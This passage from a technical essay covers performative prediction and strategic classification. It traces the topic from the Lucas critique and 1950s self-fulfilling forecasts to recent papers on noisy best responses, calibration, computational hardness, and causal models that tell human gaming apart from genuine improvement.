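Lucas had also described how forecasters retrained their models. They rarely used figures from before 1947, although in theory more data should always have improved their estimates. They also re-estimated their equations often and corrected them by hand. If an equation had predicted too high for several periods in a row, they lowered its intercept by the average error. Lucas thought this sensible and compared it to a method by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott that treats θ as drifting at random and gives recent data more weight. He suggested that some of the drift came from people adapting their decisions to changed conditions. But the refitted equations were still no guide to the effects of new policies.

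Lucas's forecasters tracked an economy whose policy someone else set, but in performative prediction the refitted model is itself the new policy, so each correction can cause the next error. The convergence theorem gives conditions under which repeated refitting settles on a stable model. The bound of 2Lε/γ implies that refitting leads close to the best policy when people respond weakly to the model, which is more than Lucas offered forecasters who refit. To use the bound, however, the model's owner has to know ε, which depends on how the data would differ under models that nobody has deployed.

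### Where the idea came from

The 2020 paper mentions neither Lucas nor Goodhart in its text or references. Its abstract describes performativity as well studied in policy-making, and the paper cites sociological work on the broader concept, including the collection *Do Economists Make Markets?* (2007). Kehrenberg and colleagues do use Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording, to describe gaming. But they deny that the field is "merely a re-packaging" of the law, since drivers who follow a navigation app and block a road are not manipulating anything.

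In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, so at least one forecast comes true. If voters favour the underdog, for example, a candidate's share of the vote might be 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 60 percent then produces 46 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent comes true. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, R jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast comes true.

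A stable model is the machine-learning counterpart of a forecast that comes true. In the 1954 argument, such a forecast has no error, so nobody could improve on it. A model that predicts individual outcomes usually has some error even when its probabilities are exactly right, as with the coin, which is why a stable model may not be optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the economists considered one public forecast of one total, whereas a model makes a separate prediction for each person and can change people's features as well as their outcomes.

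### Criticism of perfect best responses

A year later, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) made the link to Lucas explicit in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. They open with his critique and the research on microfoundations that followed it, then argue that the usual microfoundations of strategic classification, which assume that everyone knows the rule and best-responds to it exactly, are a poor basis for classifiers.

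Their first objection is that the model predicts data that rarely occur. If everyone either moves exactly to the threshold or stays put, there should be a cluster of people at the threshold and a gap just below it. Many American lenders required a credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850, for their best loans, yet a 2003 dataset of these scores shows no jump at 620. This example is not conclusive, because lenders also look at other information and don't all use the same cut-off. Yelp's restaurant ratings, which the site rounds to the nearest half star, show no significant jump at the rounding points either. Jumps did appear in New York's high-school exit exams when teachers could nudge their own pupils' marks over the pass line, and disappeared after a grading reform. Letting the costs of moving differ between people doesn't remove the problem, because nobody in the model ever moves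 only part of the way to the threshold.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with a single feature and a threshold rule, stable points disappear if any fraction of the population, however small, never responds. In the school example, the bar would stop at 120 if every family responded. Suppose instead that one family in ten ignores the rule, and the bar has climbed to 119. Every family that responds has left the range from 80 to 118 books, so the only families left with 101 to 118 books are suitable ones that ignored the rule. On these data, the school can lower the bar to 101 and admit them without admitting any more unsuitable families. Once it does, the families that respond settle for 101 books too, and the bar starts rising again.

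The last objection concerns the people judged. The social burden of a rule is the average cost to suitable people of being accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider every kind of behaviour in which people spend less on changing their features than acceptance is worth, and in which lowering the threshold never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Under mild further assumptions, perfect best responses lead to the highest optimal threshold, and so to the greatest social burden. If real applicants respond less than perfectly, a school that sets its threshold at 140 makes suitable families buy books unnecessarily. The Kenyan experiment suggests that this matters in practice.

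Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response, a model in which each person best-responds to θ plus their own random error. Some people aim too low and fail, while others overshoot. The pile and the gap disappear, and stable points, at least locally stable ones, still exist when part of the population never responds. The optimal threshold imposes no more burden than under perfect best responses, and strictly less in the simplest case. As the errors shrink, the model approaches perfect best responses. A decision-maker could estimate the size of the errors by asking people how they understand the rule, without first deploying a bad rule.

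The alternative is plausible, but the support for it comes from theorems and simulated populations, and it keeps the assumed cost function. Its main advantage is that it tests microfoundations in a way Lucas would have recognised, by requiring them to reproduce the aggregate data that people's behaviour generates. Some of the forward-looking models that Estrella and Fuhrer examined had failed a similar test in macroeconomics.

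### Calibrated but useless predictions, and hard cases

In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that self-consistent forecasts exist, but not how to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returns to this problem, which it places "at the heart of the famous Lucas critique". It gives an efficient method for cases in which predictions affect people's outcomes but not their features. The method produces calibrated predictions, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and it can ensure this within many overlapping groups at once. It works even when outcomes respond discontinuously to predictions, because the predictor can choose at random between nearby values.

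Such predictions can still be worthless. In Perdomo's example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the published prediction p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible here. Always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, would make the outcome almost certain to match the prediction, with an error of 0.01. Calibration doesn't distinguish these predictors because nearly every prediction in this example is almost self-fulfilling.

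Finding a stable model can also be hard when people respond strongly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ rises above 1, where the convergence theorem stops applying. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. The result holds for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with θ, and the more precise the answer has to be, the closer to 1 the ratio at which the problem becomes hard. Extra regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, increases γ and can bring the ratio back below 1, but it may also remove the stable points the owner was looking for.

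These are worst-case results, so particular problems may be much easier, as the credit simulation was at ε = 25. They don't contradict Perdomo's efficient method, because that method leaves features unchanged and may randomise, while Anagnostides and colleagues look for a single set of parameters. For strategic classification, they proved that finding even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, is hard in general, so a search by small improvements can't reliably avoid the hardness result of Hardt and colleagues.

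## Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise (2020): telling gaming from improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses a hiring example to show that a model that treats every change of features as gaming leaves out real improvement. A software company screens job applicants with a classifier that gives credit for contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the classifier makes them better engineers. But if skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make applicants more skilled, and the company has encouraged gaming.

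The company's past data may fit both explanations equally well. For example, skill and contributions, measured in standard deviations from the average, might have a correlation of 0.6. With normally distributed noise, "contributions = 0.6 × skill + noise" and "skill = 0.6 × contributions + noise" produce exactly the same data. But if every applicant raises their contributions by 1, average skill stays the same in the first case and rises by 0.6 in the second.

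### A formal definition of improvement

Miller and colleagues write such stories as structural causal models. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise, and a causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. In performative prediction, D(θ) gives the data that follow a model's deployment but not the mechanism. Here the mechanism is that people respond to a rule f by intervening on their own features. The improvement that f brings is

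I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The first term is a counterfactual, the average outcome that the same people would have with their new features, given what their original features reveal about them. Miller and colleagues say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, many people may still game a rule that counts as incentivising improvement.

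It is tempting to conclude that a rule must reward causes of the outcome to bring improvement. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample:

X = noise, Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise.

One can think of X as practice, Y as skill and Z as contributions, in the story where skill causes contributions. The rule f(z) = z rewards only contributions. Changing X by a and Z by b costs

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

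The best response is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Since Y moves one for one with X, I(f) = −C₁₂.

If C₁₁ = 1, C₁₂ = −0.5 and C₂₂ = 1.25, people raise X by 0.5 and Z by 1, and average skill rises by 0.5. They practise because it lowers the cost of contributing: raising Z by 1 costs 0.625 on its own but only 0.5 with the practice included. If C₁₂ = 0 and the other two entries are 1, people raise Z by 1 and leave X alone, so skill doesn't change. If C₁₂ = 0.5 and the other entries are as in the first case, practice raises the cost of contributing, so people practise less and skill falls by 0.5. Whether a rule improves skill therefore depends on the costs as well as on the causal graph. Even when skill improves, the rule can become inaccurate. In the first case, scores rise by twice as much as skill, so the rule now overstates it.

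### Why designing an improving rule takes causal knowledge

Theorem 4.1 concerns a procedure that takes any data distribution and any cost function, returns a rule with I(f) above zero if one exists, and otherwise reports failure. Suppose its owner knows which variables have a direct link but not which way the arrows point. The owner can then find the direction of every arrow with one call per link. For the link between contributions and skill, the steps are:

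1. Take skill as the outcome and the other variables as features, and add a copy of the contributions that preserves their original number.
2. Make it free to change the contributions, and make every other change cost more than any decision is worth.
3. Ask the procedure for an improving rule.

If skill causes contributions, changing the contributions cannot affect skill, because causal graphs have no loops. The procedure must then report failure. If contributions cause skill, there is an improving rule that computes a target number of contributions from a copy of each person's original features and accepts only those who reach it. The rule needs the copy because the right target may depend on the original number of contributions, which people change when they respond.

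Observational data alone cannot in general determine which way the causal arrows point, as the example with the correlation of 0.6 shows. A procedure that always succeeds must therefore use another source of causal information. The theorem requires people to best-respond only approximately, so the criticism that people don't best-respond perfectly applies less to it than to the 2016 game.

The procedure does assume that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. Under standard technical conditions, this holds when each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if Y = εX, where ε is independent noise with mean zero. A larger X then makes Y more variable but leaves its average at zero, so the procedure would return failure even though X causes Y.

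The theorem also requires a very powerful procedure, which must work for artificial costs and with any variable as the outcome. A company that finds one rule that improves skill has learned much less than the whole causal graph. Miller and colleagues describe their findings as "not hardness results per se" and conclude only that attempts to design incentives for improvement are unlikely to succeed without causal reasoning.

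"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves a parallel result for cost functions. Several papers after 2016 assumed that a change costs nothing unless it raises the expected outcome, and that larger improvements cost more. Anyone who can construct such cost functions from data can also work out which way the arrows in the causal graph point. For example, if people can change only their contributions, the cost is zero everywhere exactly when contributions do not affect skill. Other cost functions do not contain this information. The Kenyan researchers, for instance, measured how hard it was to send more texts without knowing whether texting affects income.

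### Was the 2016 game causal?

The claim in the title fits the 2016 paper poorly. Miller and colleagues interpret that paper's true classifier h as "the strongest possible causal model", in which a person's features fully determine the outcome. But Hardt and colleagues apply h only to the original features. If h were causal, a family in the school example that bought enough books to get above 100 would become suitable, and every bar from 101 to 140 would classify every family correctly, instead of only the bar of 140.

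Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, interpret the game in a way that fits its scoring better. In their causal graph, the game is the special case in which no feature that people can change causes the outcome.

The two interpretations differ in what stays fixed. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes strategic classification as a setting in which P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the features, remains stable. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that it does if the rule uses only causes of the outcome and these are independent of the unobserved causes. It need not remain stable for features that merely correlate with the outcome, such as the number of books once the school has announced its bar.

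### The likeness to Lucas and its limits

Miller and colleagues start from failed incentive schemes, such as rewards for punctuality that did not make employees more productive. They cite neither Lucas nor Goodhart, but their demand for knowledge that still holds after an intervention is close to Lucas's demand for policy-invariant relationships. The equation that determines skill must stay the same when applicants respond to the rule.

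Lucas worried about how policy affects behaviour, but in the 2020 paper a given cost function determines that, and the difficulty lies in how behaviour affects outcomes. Lucas's suppliers could not game anything, because their output was itself the outcome of interest. The causal model also assumes that the equation for skill is the same under every rule, which would be wrong if people learned less from contributions they made only to get a job.

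### Learning causes from people's responses

In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) show how a decision-maker can get causal information that past data lack by changing its rule and observing the results. They assume linear outcomes and quadratic costs. The decision-maker first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome, then rewards one visible feature at a time and records the change. With d visible features, this takes d + 1 rounds, which can run in parallel on separate groups. To raise outcomes the most for a given overall size of the weights, the decision-maker weights each feature in proportion to the change that rewarding it produced.

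The paper's example is a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving directly lower accident costs, by one unit each. Buying a new car adds two units of defensive driving, because people want to protect it, while learning to ride a motorcycle takes two away. Rewarding car ownership therefore improves safety by two units, rewarding minivans has no effect, and rewarding licences reduces safety by one unit (1 − 2 = −1). The best rule for safety rewards car ownership and penalises licences, even though only the licence directly lowers accident costs.

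The most accurate rule may differ from the others. Owning a minivan helps to predict safe driving, because many minivan drivers are careful parents. Even if the insurer can see all the causes, the true causal coefficients do not in general serve every aim at once. Shavit and colleagues write that they do, but their own formula for the best rule also depends on how easily people can change each feature.

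Estimating the causal coefficients is harder when people's backgrounds affect both their features and their outcomes. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) treat the changing rule as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is independent of people's backgrounds. They estimate how much the rule moves the features and how much it moves the outcome, then calculate the causal coefficients from those two estimates. In a simulation based on the records of 1,000 students, they set the effect of the SAT, an American admissions test, on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression still attributed about 0.05 grade points to 100 extra SAT points, while the instrumental estimate converged to zero.

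Harris and colleagues point out that a rule is not a valid instrument in the model of Shavit and colleagues, where people's actions also change hidden causes. In the insurer example, the method would estimate an effect of 2 for car ownership and −1 for the licence, when the true effects are 0 and 1.

Trying out rules makes decisions less accurate in the meantime, and each round lasts until the outcomes are known. The Lucas critique also applies to trials, because people may respond differently to a trial than to a permanent rule. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), a paper on macroeconomics, explains that the critique depends on whether people perceive a disturbance within a stable regime or a change that alters their own decision rules. An applicant who expects this year's admission rule to be gone next year may cram for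 a test but is unlikely to start a three-year course. A trial could therefore understate how much improvement a lasting rule would bring.

### Accuracy and welfare

Horowitz and Rosenfeld aim to keep a classifier accurate when people's responses change their outcomes, whether or not those outcomes improve. Their method predicts how people will change their features and how those changes will affect their outcomes. On card fraud data, it reached 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 78.4 percent for a method that accounted only for gaming and 66.7 percent for one that ignored people's responses. On spam data, the gaming-only method caused 7.2 percent of users to go from good outcomes to bad ones. Its accuracy would have been 91.2 percent if outcomes had stayed fixed, as it assumed, but was actually 84.0 percent. However, the researchers simulated the responses and constructed the outcome function.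 For the spam test, they designed that function so that too much of one useful feature was harmful.

The new method's accuracy left users worse off. In the fraud test, their average welfare, the value of the decision minus the cost of changing, was −0.65, compared with 0.25 under the method that didn't anticipate their responses. This measure counts every acceptance as a gain, even for a borrower who later defaults. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) include the later loss in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They prove, under some assumptions about the population and the available rules, that people who care only about acceptance lose when an institution starts to anticipate their responses, but that people can gain if a wrong acceptance would hurt them enough later. The benefits may also be uneven. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025),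 in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, found that the loss from giving groups equal incentives to improve is largest when the groups already differ in the features they are meant to improve.

### Which features are safe to use

Góis and colleagues also show when a rule that uses only causes can be perfectly accurate. Suppose a borrower repays if their income score plus a hidden 0 or 1 for family background is at least 1. For income scores from 0 up to 1, repayment depends on background. If the lender requires a score of 1 and everyone in that range is willing to reach it, they will all repay, whatever their background. The rule stays accurate if people become willing to do even more to raise their scores. When outcomes remain partly random, no rule is perfect. Even so, the loss of a causes-only rule fitted to old data stays bounded after people respond,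 whereas the loss of a rule that also uses other features can grow without limit.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, avoid sorting features into causes and non-causes by assuming that P(Y|X) stays valid when people change their features. With a single feature, the best threshold then lies between the one for people who do not respond and the higher one for people who only game. But this assumes an answer to the question Miller and colleagues raised. In the hiring example, it means assuming that contributions build skill, which the company cannot establish from its data.

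Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, look for relationships that survive people's interventions. They find that a predictor can safely use effects of the outcome as well as its causes, provided people cannot manipulate those effects, directly or through other features. For example, a company could use the result of a well-supervised coding test even if people learn nothing from taking it. The "stable blanket" consists of the outcome's causes, these safe effects and the safe effects' other causes. Kühne and colleagues prove that a predictor based on it does at least as well as one based on causes alone, both against people who want to maximise its error and against people who want a favourable prediction at low cost. The decision-maker does not need to know the cost function. If people have other aims, the predictor based on causes alone can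 do better.

If the graph is unknown, they search past data from several environments for sets of features whose relationship with the outcome did not change. This is much like the test of super exogeneity that Ericsson and Irons ran on British money demand, and it has a similar weakness, since a relationship that held through past changes may not hold when people respond to a new rule.

They tried the method on a physical device, a tunnel with a lamp and light sensors, where a simulated opponent could interfere with one pair of sensors to lower the prediction. A predictor that used every measurement did worst when the opponent had a lot of freedom. The search selected a predictor that used the lamp settings and a pair of sensors the opponent could not interfere with. This predictor had the lowest error, or tied for it, unless the opponent had very little freedom. A predictor based on the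 device's published causal graph would have left out those sensors, apparently because the graph omits some common influence on them, such as background light.
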